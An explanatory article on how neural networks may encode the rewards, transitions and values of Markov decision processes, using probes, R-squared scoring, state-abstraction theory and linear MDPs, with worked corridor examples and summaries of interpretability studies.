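# How neural networks encode the rewards, transitions and values of a Markov decision process, and whether the encoding is linear

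## Markov decision processes, activations and probes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an environment in which an agent makes decisions one step at a time. It specifies the possible states, the actions available to the agent, the probability of each next state and the reward for each action. Researchers often train neural networks to act in such an environment or to predict what happens in it, but they rarely give the network the MDP itself. Instead, the network receives boards, moves or screen images, and perhaps a score. If it performs well, the numbers it computes may encode the environment's rewards, its transition probabilities or the values that follow from them, or the network may rely on rules of thumb instead.

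*200 COP in MI*, a post from a series on problems in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained networks), lists as an open question which of these happens in agents trained by reward. Early experiments on board games addressed a narrower question. *Transformers Learn Transition Dynamics when Trained to Predict Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2024) points out that those experiments looked inside the network for the current state of the game, but not for the parameters that govern how the data arise. If a network does hold such a quantity, a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers may be enough to recover it, or it may take a more complicated formula.

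### The decision process and its values

In the notation of Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Making Linear MDPs Practical via Contrastive Representation Learning*, lightly rearranged, an MDP is a tuple of six items:

$$(S, A, P, R, \rho, \gamma)$$

$S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the environment moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking that action there. The starting distribution $\rho$ gives the probability of beginning in each state. The discount factor $\gamma$, above 0 and at most 1, is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. The process is called "Markov" because the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

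A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. Once there is a policy, one can ask how well the agent will do from a given state. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected sum of discounted rewards when the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same sum when the agent first takes action $a$, whatever the policy recommends, and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

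$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

Nobody needs to add up infinitely many terms to find these numbers. The total from here on is the first reward plus $\gamma$ times the total from the next state on, which gives

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

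and $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the actions, weighted by the policy. Substituting one into the other yields the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')\right]$$

There is one such equation for each state, and with finitely many states and $\gamma$ below 1 the whole set has exactly one solution.

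For example, suppose an agent moves along a corridor with four positions, 0 to 3. It starts at 0 and can step left or right; a step left from position 0 leaves it where it is. Any action at position 3 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other reward is zero. The discount factor is 0.5, and the policy always moves right. We can compute the values by working backwards from position 3, where $V(3) = 1$ because the episode ends after that reward. Then $V(2) = 0 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, and similarly $V(1) = 0.25$ and $V(0) = 0.125$.

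| Position | $R$ | $V$ | $Q$ for right | $Q$ for left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The column for left shows what one wrong step costs. From position 2 the agent falls back to position 1, worth 0.25, and the delay halves that to 0.125. (Some textbooks pay the reward on arrival at position 3 instead, which would make position 2 worth 1. The convention here attaches the reward to the position where the agent acts.)

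Now suppose the agent always moves left. The corridor's transitions and rewards are unchanged, but the values of positions 0, 1 and 2 all drop to zero. Values depend on both the environment and the policy, so it is useful to distinguish the parameters of an MDP from the quantities derived from them.

### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers), computes weighted sums of its entries, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and outputs a new vector. Training adjusts the weights, which stay fixed afterwards. The activations are the numbers a layer computes for a particular input, so they change with the input. If the input is a state of the environment, the activation vector at a chosen layer is the network's code for that state. A network for the corridor would have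 four such codes at each layer, one for each position.

Many of the networks in this field are transformers, the architecture behind current language models, which read a sequence of tokens such as words or game moves. A transformer first converts each token into a vector, its embedding. Each layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running total is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. A layer has two parts. Attention heads bring in information from other places in the sequence, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small ordinary network, works on each place by itself. Writing $x^l$ for the stream as it enters layer $l$, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations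 in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, give the two additions as

$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + \sum_h \text{Att}_h(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

Because the residual stream is a sum, any weighted sum of its entries splits into a share from each earlier component, so a researcher who finds a value or reward there can trace which heads and layers supplied it. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights that read from and write to it, and leave the network's behaviour unchanged. The individual entries therefore have no special status. A combination of many entries may rise with the value of a state even when no single entry does.

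### Training a probe

To find such a combination, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen property from a network's activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method's limits and its wide use on language models. The linear version goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Only the probe's weights are updated during its training, so that it measures the network without changing it.

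The procedure is short. One runs the frozen network on many inputs and stores the activation vector $h$ for each. Next to each vector one stores the correct answer $y$, which comes from outside the network; for the corridor, it might be the value that the Bellman equation assigns to the position. Then one fits a regression from $h$ to $y$. A linear probe has the form

$$\hat{y} = W h + b$$

and the usual non-linear probe is a network with one hidden layer,

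$$\hat{y} = W_1\,\text{ReLU}(W_2 h + b_2) + b_1$$

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The matrices $W$ hold the probe's weights and the vectors $b$ its constant offsets, which some papers leave out. When the answer is a category and not a number, a further function, the softmax, turns the outputs into probabilities.

Chen and colleagues use probes that predict seven numbers from 512 activations. Their linear probe has 3,584 weights. Their non-linear probe adds a hidden layer of 512 units and has 265,728 weights, about 74 times as many. Linear probes are also easier to fit. As Alain and Bengio note, the problem is convex with the standard losses, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum, whereas the fit of a non-linear probe might.

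The last step is to score the probe on data it has not seen. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a typical case, probes the memory that an agent carries from one step to the next as it plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The study trains its probes on 106,600 transitions and tests them on another 25,700, from 1,000 episodes on levels in a separate validation set. It also probes earlier versions of the agent, saved during training, and uses different training and test data for each version because the probed concepts depend on how the agent behaves. The same precaution applies to state values, which also depend on the policy.

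Alain and Bengio warn that a probe with too many inputs may memorise its training examples, which can ruin the measurement. Some early layers of the image network Inception v3, for example, would give a probe a few million inputs per image.

### Scoring with R-squared

For numerical quantities the usual score is R-squared. It compares the probe's mean squared error (MSE) with the mean squared error of a baseline that ignores the activations and always predicts the average (MST):

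$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{MST}}$$

A perfect probe has an R-squared of 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average has an R-squared of 0. Suppose a layer of a corridor network has a single activation, $h$, equal to the position. The best straight-line fit to the four values is $\hat{V} = 0.0375 + 0.2875\,h$, which predicts 0.0375, 0.325, 0.6125 and 0.9. Its R-squared is 0.92, which seems close to perfect even though the true values double at every step and so do not lie on a straight line.

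A least-squares probe with an offset cannot have an $R^2$ below 0 on the data used to fit it, because setting $W$ to zero and predicting the average already gives an $R^2$ of 0. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample $R^2$*, give the range on held-out data as minus infinity to 1. A negative value means that the average would have predicted better.

The corridor shows how this happens. A line fitted only to positions 0 and 1 predicts 0.375 and 0.5 for positions 2 and 3, where the true values are 0.5 and 1. Its mean squared error is 0.133. Predicting the average of the two held-out values, 0.75, for both positions gives an error of only 0.0625, so R-squared is about −1.1. Hawinkel and colleagues instead use the average of the training data as the baseline, because nobody making a real prediction knows the average of the test data. That baseline predicts 0.1875 for both positions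 and does much worse than the line, so the same predictions have an R-squared of 0.65.

Negative scores also arise when a probe has many inputs and few examples. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) derives a formula for the R-squared to expect from ordinary least squares on unseen data. Let $n$ be the number of examples, $p$ the number of inputs and $\rho_{in}^2$ the share of the variance that the inputs truly explain. With a correction factor in the formula set to 1, the expected score is approximately

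$$\frac{n\psi - 1}{n - 1}, \qquad \psi = \rho_{in}^2 - \frac{(1 - \rho_{in}^2)(p+1)}{n - p - 1}$$

If 512 activations truly explain 30 per cent of the variance in some quantity, the expected score is just under 0.30 with 100,000 examples but about −0.44 with 1,000. With 1,000 examples, the true share would have to exceed 51 per cent for the expected score to be above zero. A researcher with too little data could wrongly conclude that the network does not encode the quantity.

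### Why the form matters

A layer can hold information in a form that is hard to use. In a network where each layer receives only the output of the one before, later layers cannot add information about the input and can only rearrange or lose it. Alain and Bengio attached linear probes to ResNet-50, a trained image classifier, and the probes' error in naming the object fell from 99 per cent on the raw image to 31 per cent at the last layer they probed. The pixels already contained the information needed to identify the object, and the layers had brought it into a form that a weighted sum could pick out. Transformer layers also begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so the next layer can use a linearly encoded quantity directly.

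A linear encoding is also easy to edit. Nanda and colleagues studied a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and found directions in its residual stream that represent the contents of each square. To change a square in the network's internal board, they added a multiple of one such direction to the stream at each layer. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Earlier researchers, working from a non-linear probe, had needed several rounds of gradient descent to make the same kind of change. Their method worked about as well, with 0.12 errors, so non-linear encodings can be edited too, but this takes more effort and the result is harder to interpret. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a blog post on the same finding,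 argues that reverse-engineering networks would be far harder if they did not generally represent features as directions.

The Othello case also shows that a linear probe can miss information that a network encodes linearly. When the labels were black, white and empty, linear probes never exceeded 75 per cent accuracy while non-linear probes reached almost 99, which suggested that the network stored the board non-linearly. Nanda and colleagues changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move, and linear probes on the same network reached 99.6 per cent. A linear probe can therefore score poorly because the quantity is absent, because the network encodes it non-linearly, or, as here, because the labels describe a slightly different quantity from the one the network encodes.

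## Which quantities can be encoded, and where

In the Othello case, the wrong labels differed from the right ones only in point of view. Labels for an MDP can describe the current state, the parameters $P$ and $R$, the values $V$ and $Q$, or the policy, so it is easy to choose labels for the wrong kind of quantity. Papers do not always distinguish these quantities. For example, Chen and colleagues probed a Connect Four transformer for action values but called them transition dynamics.

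### Knowing one quantity without another

Suppose every action earns the same reward $c$ and the process never ends. Then

$$V = c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

in every state, under every policy and for any $P$. With $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, every state is worth 2. A network could output these values without any information about where actions lead, and a researcher who read them off could not work out $P$. In the other direction, $P$, $R$ and the policy do determine $V$ through the Bellman equation, but a network that holds all three may never carry out the calculation.

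Different values can also have the same best policy. Moving right is the best policy in the corridor whether the reward at position 3 is 1 or 100, but every value is a hundred times larger in the second case. An agent can find the best action from the action values by picking the largest. To find it from the state values $V$, it also needs to know $P$, so that it can tell which action leads to the better position.

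State and value are harder to separate. In a fixed environment with a fixed policy, $V$ depends only on the state, so any encoding that distinguishes all the states also determines $V$. In the corridor network whose single activation $h$ equals the position, $V = 2^{h-3}$. A non-linear probe could learn this formula and score almost perfectly, even though the network encoded only the position and the probe computed $V$ from it.

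### One environment or a family of them

If a network is trained and probed in only one environment, $P$ and $R$ are constants. Training can build them into the weights, while the activations vary only with the current state and the history. A probe cannot test whether the activations encode a constant, because it can fit the constant with its offset $b$ and ignore the activations. R-squared would also be undefined, because the labels have no variance. The parameters that apply to the current state, such as its next-state probabilities and the reward for acting in it, do vary. They are functions of the state, like $V$, and raise the same difficulty.

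Now consider a family of corridors. A step right succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves the agent where it is, and $p$ changes from one episode to the next. For an agent that always tries to move right, the Bellman equation at position 2 is

$$V(2) = 0.5\,[\,p \times 1 + (1-p)\,V(2)\,], \qquad \text{so} \qquad V(2) = \frac{p}{1+p}$$

and each step further from the reward multiplies the value by the same factor. Position 2 is worth 0.5 when $p = 1$ but only 0.33 when $p = 0.5$, and position 0 drops from 0.125 to 0.037. The weights cannot hold the current $p$, because it changes and they do not. A network that predicts these values well has to estimate $p$ from the steps it has seen in the episode, or read it from the input, and that estimate has to appear in its activations. Language models that read about a new environment are in the same position, and *Few-Shot Demonstrations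 Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which a longer context reorganises their representations.

### A probe that stores the transitions itself

In a fixed environment, a probe can learn the transition probabilities from its own training data. The clearest case is a network with one-hot codes, where the code for each state has a 1 in that state's own place and zeros everywhere else. Let $y_i$ be a one-hot vector for the state that came next in example $i$, and fit a linear probe without an offset. Multiplying $W$ by a one-hot code simply picks out one column, $w_s$, so the least-squares problem splits into a separate problem for each state:

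$$\min_W \sum_i \lVert y_i - W h_i \rVert^2 = \sum_s \min_{w_s} \sum_{i:\, s_i = s} \lVert y_i - w_s \rVert^2$$

The best $w_s$ is the average of the $y_i$ that followed state $s$, so its entries are the observed frequencies of each next state. With enough data, the probe's weights approach the transition matrix.

For example, suppose the corridor agent steps right with probability 0.75 and left with probability 0.25. The fitted weights are then:

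| Next | From 0 | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Episode ends | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The probe predicts the next-state probabilities perfectly, even though the codes contain nothing about the corridor's layout and would be the same if position 0 led straight to position 3. These probabilities are averaged over the policy, so getting $P$ itself would require a separate probe for each action.

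The codes need not be one-hot. Four random vectors of 512 activations, one for each position, are almost certainly linearly independent, so for any choice of targets some $W$ maps each vector to its target. An untrained network would therefore pass this test, whether the labels were values, rewards or arbitrary numbers.

Testing on held-out states exposes the problem, which new visits to the same four positions would hide because the probe has already stored an answer for each. If position 2 never occurs in the training data, nothing determines the probe's third column, and the smallest least-squares solution leaves it at zero, so the probe gives no weight to any next position when tested there. If the network's code is instead the position number and the agent always moves right, a probe with an offset, fitted on positions 0 and 1, learns to add one and correctly predicts 3 for position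 2. This success depends partly on how the codes are arranged. That arrangement may still come from the input rather than from training if the network receives the position as a number, so the untrained-network control is also needed.

### Transitions held in the weights

A network can also hold the transition probabilities in its weights, where a probe on the activations would not look for them. Take a network that receives a one-hot state $x$, written here as a row vector, and predicts the next state. It multiplies $x$ by an input matrix $E$ and then by an output matrix $U$, and a softmax turns the results into probabilities:

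$$\hat{P}(s' \mid s) = \frac{\exp\,(EU)_{ss'}}{\sum_j \exp\,(EU)_{sj}}$$

Suppose training succeeds, so that the predicted probabilities match the true ones. Taking logarithms gives

$$(EU)_{ss'} = \log P(s' \mid s) + c_s$$

where $c_s$ is the logarithm of the denominator. It is the same for every next state, so each row of $EU$ equals a row of $\log P$ plus a constant. The softmax depends only on differences within a row, so training does not fix the constant. In the row for position 1 of the corridor, the entries for positions 2 and 0 must differ by $\log(0.75/0.25)$, about 1.10. They could be −0.29 and −1.39, or 5.10 and 4.

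In practice, this holds only approximately. An impossible transition has a log probability of minus infinity, which finite weights can only approach. If the middle layer has fewer activations than there are states, $EU$ may also have too low a rank to match $\log P$ everywhere.

Neither matrix encodes the transitions by itself, because multiplying $E$ by any invertible matrix and $U$ by its inverse changes no predictions. The activations are the row of $E$ for the current state. A weighted sum of them gives the log-probabilities up to the constant, but generally not the probabilities. A linear classifier with a softmax could therefore succeed where a least-squares probe for probabilities fails. Deeper networks are harder to read in this way, because attention and non-linear functions come between the input and output matrices.

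### What a network can afford to discard

The codes described so far keep every state distinct, but a network can often perform its task with fewer distinctions. The theory of state abstraction describes which ones it can drop. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) defines a state abstraction as a function $\phi$ that maps each state to an abstract state. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) applies the idea to networks by treating the activations at a late layer as $\phi(s)$ and the remaining layers as a function that computes values from it. If two states have exactly the same activations at that layer, neither the later layers nor a probe at that layer can distinguish them.

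The standard classification of state abstractions comes from a 2006 paper by Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* lists its five types, of which three matter most here. The symbol $Q^*(s,a)$ denotes the highest action value any policy can achieve, and $\pi^*$ denotes a policy that always takes the action with the highest $Q^*$.

**Model-irrelevance** requires that if $\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2)$, then for every action $a$ and every abstract state $x$

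$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{s' \in x} P(s' \mid s_1, a) = \sum_{s' \in x} P(s' \mid s_2, a)$$

where $s' \in x$ means that $\phi$ maps $s'$ to $x$. Abel's example of a wide hallway with the exit at the far end fits this definition. The agent's sideways position affects neither its reward nor its progress, so a network can discard it and keep only the distance along the hallway. It can still predict future rewards and future distances.

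The condition preserves only the transitions between abstract states, which may contain much less information than the original $P$. If the reward is constant, for example, merging all states into one satisfies the condition. A network can also meet the condition without containing a transition model. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the definition requires only that the merged states agree, not that the codes themselves have a transition system.

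**Q\*-irrelevance** requires that merged states have the same $Q^*(s,a)$ for every action. Suppose the corridor also has a side room where stepping right gives a reward of 0.5, stepping left gives 0.125, and either ends the episode. These are also the action values at position 2, so a network could use one code for both places. That code would not show whether the reward comes now or later, or whether the agent can still reach position 3. Because the two places have the same values but different rewards, one cannot work out the rewards from values alone.

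**Policy-irrelevance** requires only that merged states share an optimal action. Moving right is optimal everywhere in the corridor (at position 3 both actions are equally good), so all four positions can share one code. A network could then play perfectly without encoding the position, the transitions or the values.

Each condition implies the next. If two states have the same rewards and the same transitions to abstract states, the Bellman equation gives them the same $Q^*$. States with the same $Q^*$ have the same best action if ties are broken consistently. Abel reports no loss of value for the last two types, so an agent can act optimally using only the abstract states.

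Researchers often probe an agent whose policy is not optimal, and a variant defined for a fixed policy is then more useful. *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (2024) defines $Q^\pi$-irrelevance, which requires merged states to have the same action values under the given policy $\pi$. Under the always-left policy, positions 0 and 1 can share a code because both actions have value zero in both positions. Position 2 needs its own code because one step right from there reaches the reward. Under the always-right policy, no two positions can share a code.

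Agents may need little of their history in practice. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) searched for short programs that replace a language model's record of past observations and actions. The programs cut the average input by up to 71 per cent in one text environment and 57 per cent in another, and the researchers detected no systematic change in success. This result concerns the text given to the model, and the model's activations might discard more or less than the programs do.

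### What language models keep while planning

*Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) used the hierarchy to test what language models keep in their activations. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether the state of a described world can be recovered from those activations, and the paper suggests that this was because their tasks required different amounts of the state. It argues that Othello cannot resolve the disagreement because the legal moves reveal most of the board, so an encoding with just enough information to predict them already represents almost the whole board.

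The text task REPLACE was designed so that different levels of abstraction can be told apart. The prompt describes a row of containers, the objects in them, the agent's location and a desired arrangement. In one example, the agent must move a beer to another container and finish holding a key and a letter. The model writes out the actions, which are moving one container left or right, grabbing an object and putting one down. Each instance takes two to six actions. A second version replaces the row with a grid of six rooms.

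The full state includes the containers' names. A model-irrelevant code can drop the names but needs the agent's location and every object's location in both the current and the desired arrangement, because the reward depends on the desired arrangement. A Q\*-irrelevant code needs the agent's location and what the agent holds, but it can replace the object locations with the next object to handle, the distances to the containers the agent still has to visit, and a list of what is within reach. A policy-irrelevant code needs only the next object and its direction.

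The models were Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion weights), Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, two Phi-3 models, Pythia 70M and a small transformer trained from scratch. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama 2 13B solved 3 per cent of the row tasks and Mistral solved 2 per cent. After fine-tuning, they solved 88 and 92 per cent respectively. The probes had one hidden layer and read the activations at the last token, from which the model predicts its next action. The scores below are recovery rates for the row version, on a scale where 0 matches random guessing and 100 is perfect.

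| Quantity | Coarsest abstraction that needs it | Llama 2 13B, examples only | Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | Mistral 7B, examples only | Mistral 7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container names | None (full state only) | 21 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Current object locations | Model-irrelevant | 4 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Agent's location | Q\*-irrelevant | 17 | 98 | 59 | 99 |
| Objects held | Q\*-irrelevant | 32 | 29 | 31 | 30 |
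| Objects within reach | Q\*-irrelevant | 44 | 91 | 54 | 95 |
| Containers still to visit | Q\*-irrelevant | 0 | 59 | 10 | 59 |
| Next object | Policy-irrelevant | 12 | 80 | 32 | 83 |
| Direction of next object | Policy-irrelevant | 18 | 92 | 46 | 92 |

Fine-tuning greatly improved the recovery of most quantities that matter for reaching the goal, and hardly changed the recovery of names and object locations. Li and colleagues conclude that training favours goal-oriented abstractions over a general model of the world. For Llama 3 8B, the average recovery rate after fine-tuning was 88 for the policy-irrelevant quantities, 73 for the Q\*-irrelevant ones and 31 for the model-irrelevant ones. The agent's location accounts for most of that last figure, and the other four model-irrelevant quantities average about 14. Held objects are a clear exception to the pattern. Li and colleagues count them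 among the successes, but report a recovery rate of about 30 both before and after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning trained the models to imitate optimal plans, so the next object and its direction were close to the training target. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on plans with random detours, which might have encouraged a more general model of the world. But the model-irrelevant average fell slightly, to 27, and the policy-irrelevant average fell to 72. In another variant, the agent had to paint some objects. A probe for whether an object within reach lacked a given colour scored 38 on a model trained on this variant and 0 on one trained on the original task.

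The object locations were still encoded in the network, but at other tokens. When the probes instead read activations averaged over each object's mentions in the prompt, the recovery rate for current locations was 96, and adding the last token's activations did not help. The recovery rate for objects within reach was 42 from the mentions alone, but 92 with the last token added. The prompt usually states where each object starts, so the activations at the mentions may encode little more than that sentence. Attention heads can still retrieve this information when it is needed, so a low score at the last token does not mean that the information is missing from the network.

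The study also offers some evidence on linearity, although it was not designed to test this. For Llama 2 13B, removing the probes' hidden layer lowered the score for objects within reach from 91 to 81 and for containers still to visit from 59 to 55. The other scores changed by less than one point. The probes for the agent's location and for the direction of the next object receive only activations, so they are linear without the hidden layer, and the probe gap for those two quantities is close to zero. Some of the other probes also receive a vector for the object, multiplied by the activations, so they are not linear probes in the usual sense even without a hidden layer.

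### How the training objective shapes the codes

*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compared two ways of training an agent other than imitating plans, DQN and PPO, on a maze with six left-or-right choices. Other researchers had used the maze to study mice. DQN learns action values and picks the action with the highest value. PPO adjusts the policy directly and learns state values only to help train the policy. The two networks had the same architecture up to their output layers, and both learned to solve the maze.

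Halvagal and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the codes for pairs of states, comparing pairs that share an optimal action with pairs that are equivalent under an MDP homomorphism. A homomorphism merges states that behave alike once their actions are renamed. For instance, in a square of four cells with the goal in one corner, the two cells next to the goal are mirror images, and "up" in one does what "right" does in the other. Model-irrelevance would not merge these cells because it compares the same action in both.

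DQN gave similar codes to homomorphic states but not to states that merely share an optimal action, and PPO did the opposite. The two groupings are different enough for this comparison to be informative, since 62 per cent of homomorphic pairs share an optimal action but only 5 per cent of pairs that share an optimal action are homomorphic. The difference between the agents might have come from their data, because DQN learns from stored past experience and PPO learns from its current behaviour. To test this, the researchers trained a third agent with SARSA, which learns values from its current behaviour. Its codes resembled DQN's, which suggests that the training objective caused the difference.

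The experiment does not show that DQN encodes the maze's transitions and PPO does not. Halvagal and colleagues acknowledge that the values in this maze have the same symmetry as the homomorphism, so DQN may only be grouping states by value. PPO's network estimates state values from the same shared layers, so those layers must contain some information about value, although its estimates were less accurate than DQN's. Two codes with a high cosine similarity can also differ along a direction that a linear probe reads easily.

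The same study described the maze in text to a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. States with the same optimal action had similar codes regardless of how the prompt described the maze. Homomorphic states had codes more similar than their shared depth in the maze would explain, but only when the prompt drew the maze as a tree, not when it listed the same connections one by one.

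## What makes an encoding linear

Researchers call an encoding linear if a weighted sum of the activations gives a value or a probability. Cosine similarity doesn't test this, because it only shows which states have similar codes. Researchers also use "linear" for two other properties, and an encoding can have one of the three without the others.

A quantity $y$ is linearly decodable from the activations $h(s)$ if some weights $w$ and offset $b$ give $w \cdot h(s) + b \approx y(s)$ on data outside the probe's training set. This depends only on the activations and the labels, regardless of how later layers use the activations.

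A stronger claim is that the network uses a direction for the quantity. A layer writes along a direction $v$ if it adds more of $v$ to the residual stream when the quantity is larger, and a later layer reads along $w$ if its output depends on $w \cdot h$. Suppose a corridor network has two activations, the position and $V$, and its later layers use only the position. A probe can recover $V$ perfectly from the second activation, but changing that activation doesn't change the network's output.

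A probe's weights may also differ from the direction in which the network encodes $V$. If a network sets two activations both equal to $V$, probes with weights $(1, 0)$, $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(3, -2)$ all recover $V$ exactly. Adding a multiple of $(3, -2)$ to the activations would make them unequal, which never happens in normal operation, so the network might respond unpredictably.

The remaining sense of "linear" comes from reinforcement learning theory and describes the environment and a set of features together. Such an environment is called a linear MDP.

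### Linear MDPs

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, wanted a learning algorithm whose need for data does not grow with the number of states. They assumed that each state and action has a known vector of $d$ features, $\phi(s,a)$, and that there are unknown vectors $\mu(s')$, one for each next state, and $\theta$ such that

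$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \phi(s,a) \cdot \mu(s'), \qquad R(s,a) = \phi(s,a) \cdot \theta$$

In their version, episodes have a fixed length, and $\mu$ and $\theta$ can change from step to step. In the discounted version, which Zhang and colleagues use, $\mu$ and $\theta$ stay fixed. The features can be complicated functions of the state, such as the output of a deep network.

In a linear MDP, every action value is linear in the same features. To see this, substitute the two assumptions into the equation for $Q^\pi$:

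$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \phi(s,a) \cdot \theta + \gamma \sum_{s'} \phi(s,a) \cdot \mu(s')\, V^\pi(s') = \phi(s,a) \cdot \Big[\theta + \gamma \sum_{s'} V^\pi(s')\, \mu(s')\Big]$$

The bracketed term does not depend on $s$ or $a$, so it is a single weight vector $w^\pi$. Changing the policy changes $w^\pi$ but not the features.

In the corridor, we can take five features that indicate where an action leads: to position 0, 1, 2 or 3, or to the end of the episode. Exactly one of them is 1 for each state and action. The transitions are then linear by construction, and so is the reward, because an action earns 1 exactly when it ends the episode. The weights for the action values are:

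| Policy | Leads to 0 | Leads to 1 | Leads to 2 | Leads to 3 | Ends episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

For example, stepping left from position 2 leads to position 1, so the value of that step under the always-right policy is 0.125, as before. Under the always-left policy, an action that leads to position 3 is still worth 0.5, because any action at position 3, even a step left, earns 1 and ends the episode.

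Jin and colleagues point out that any MDP with finitely many states and actions is a linear MDP if each state-action pair has its own one-hot feature. The corridor would need eight such features. The linear MDP assumption is therefore informative only when there are far fewer features than state-action pairs.

Probes are usually applied to an encoding of the state alone. Concatenating the features $\phi(s,a)$ of all the actions gives one vector per state, and each $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is linear in that vector. The state value $V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\phi(s,a) \cdot w^\pi$ is also linear in it if the policy has the same action probabilities in every state. If those probabilities vary between states, $V^\pi$ contains products of the policy and the features, and it need not be linear.

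Real environments may satisfy the assumption only approximately. Jin and colleagues show that if the transition probabilities (in total variation distance) and the rewards are each within $\zeta$ of linear, then every action value is within $2H\zeta$ of a linear function, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. With rewards between 0 and 1, values can range from 0 to $H$, so the error is at most a fraction $2\zeta$ of that range.

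The action values can be linear in features that do not make the transitions linear, so the converse does not hold. If every step in the corridor earns a reward of 1 and the episode never ends, every action value is again 2 when $\gamma = 0.5$. With a single feature that is always 1, the reward is 1 times that feature and every action value is 2 times it, so both are linear. The transitions are not linear in this feature, because $P(s' \mid s,a) = 1 \times \mu(s')$ would have to be the same for every state and action, whereas a step right from position 1 leads to 2 and a step left leads to 0.

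Jin and colleagues prove a partial converse under a much stronger condition. The Bellman update of a function $Q$ is the reward plus the discounted average of $Q$ at the next state under a given policy. If there are finitely many states, each state has two actions with different features, and the update of every linear function is linear for every policy, then the transitions must be linear too. To prove this, they choose a state $s_0$ and a linear function whose values for two actions there differ by 1, and compare two policies that differ only in which of these actions they choose at $s_0$. The two updates differ by $\gamma P(s_0 \mid s,a)$, which must be linear because it is the difference of two linear functions. Recovering the values of one trained policy with a probe establishes far less than this condition requires, so it is only weak evidence that the transitions are linear.

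### The same quantity in different codes

Suppose a state consists of two bits, $x$ and $y$, and the reward is 1 when they differ. All four states are equally common.

| $x$ | $y$ | $xy$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whether a linear probe can read out the reward depends on the code, as in an example with four equally likely states, given by two bits $x$ and $y$, where the reward is 1 if the bits differ and 0 otherwise. If the network's code is $(x, y)$, the best linear probe has an R-squared of 0. The average reward is 0.5 whether $x$ is 0 or 1, and the same is true of $y$, so the best weights are both zero and the probe predicts 0.5 for every state. If the code also includes the product $xy$, the probe is exact, because the reward equals $x + y - 2xy$. A one-hot code for the states 00, 01, 10 and 11 also gives an exact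 probe, with weights 0, 1, 1 and 0.

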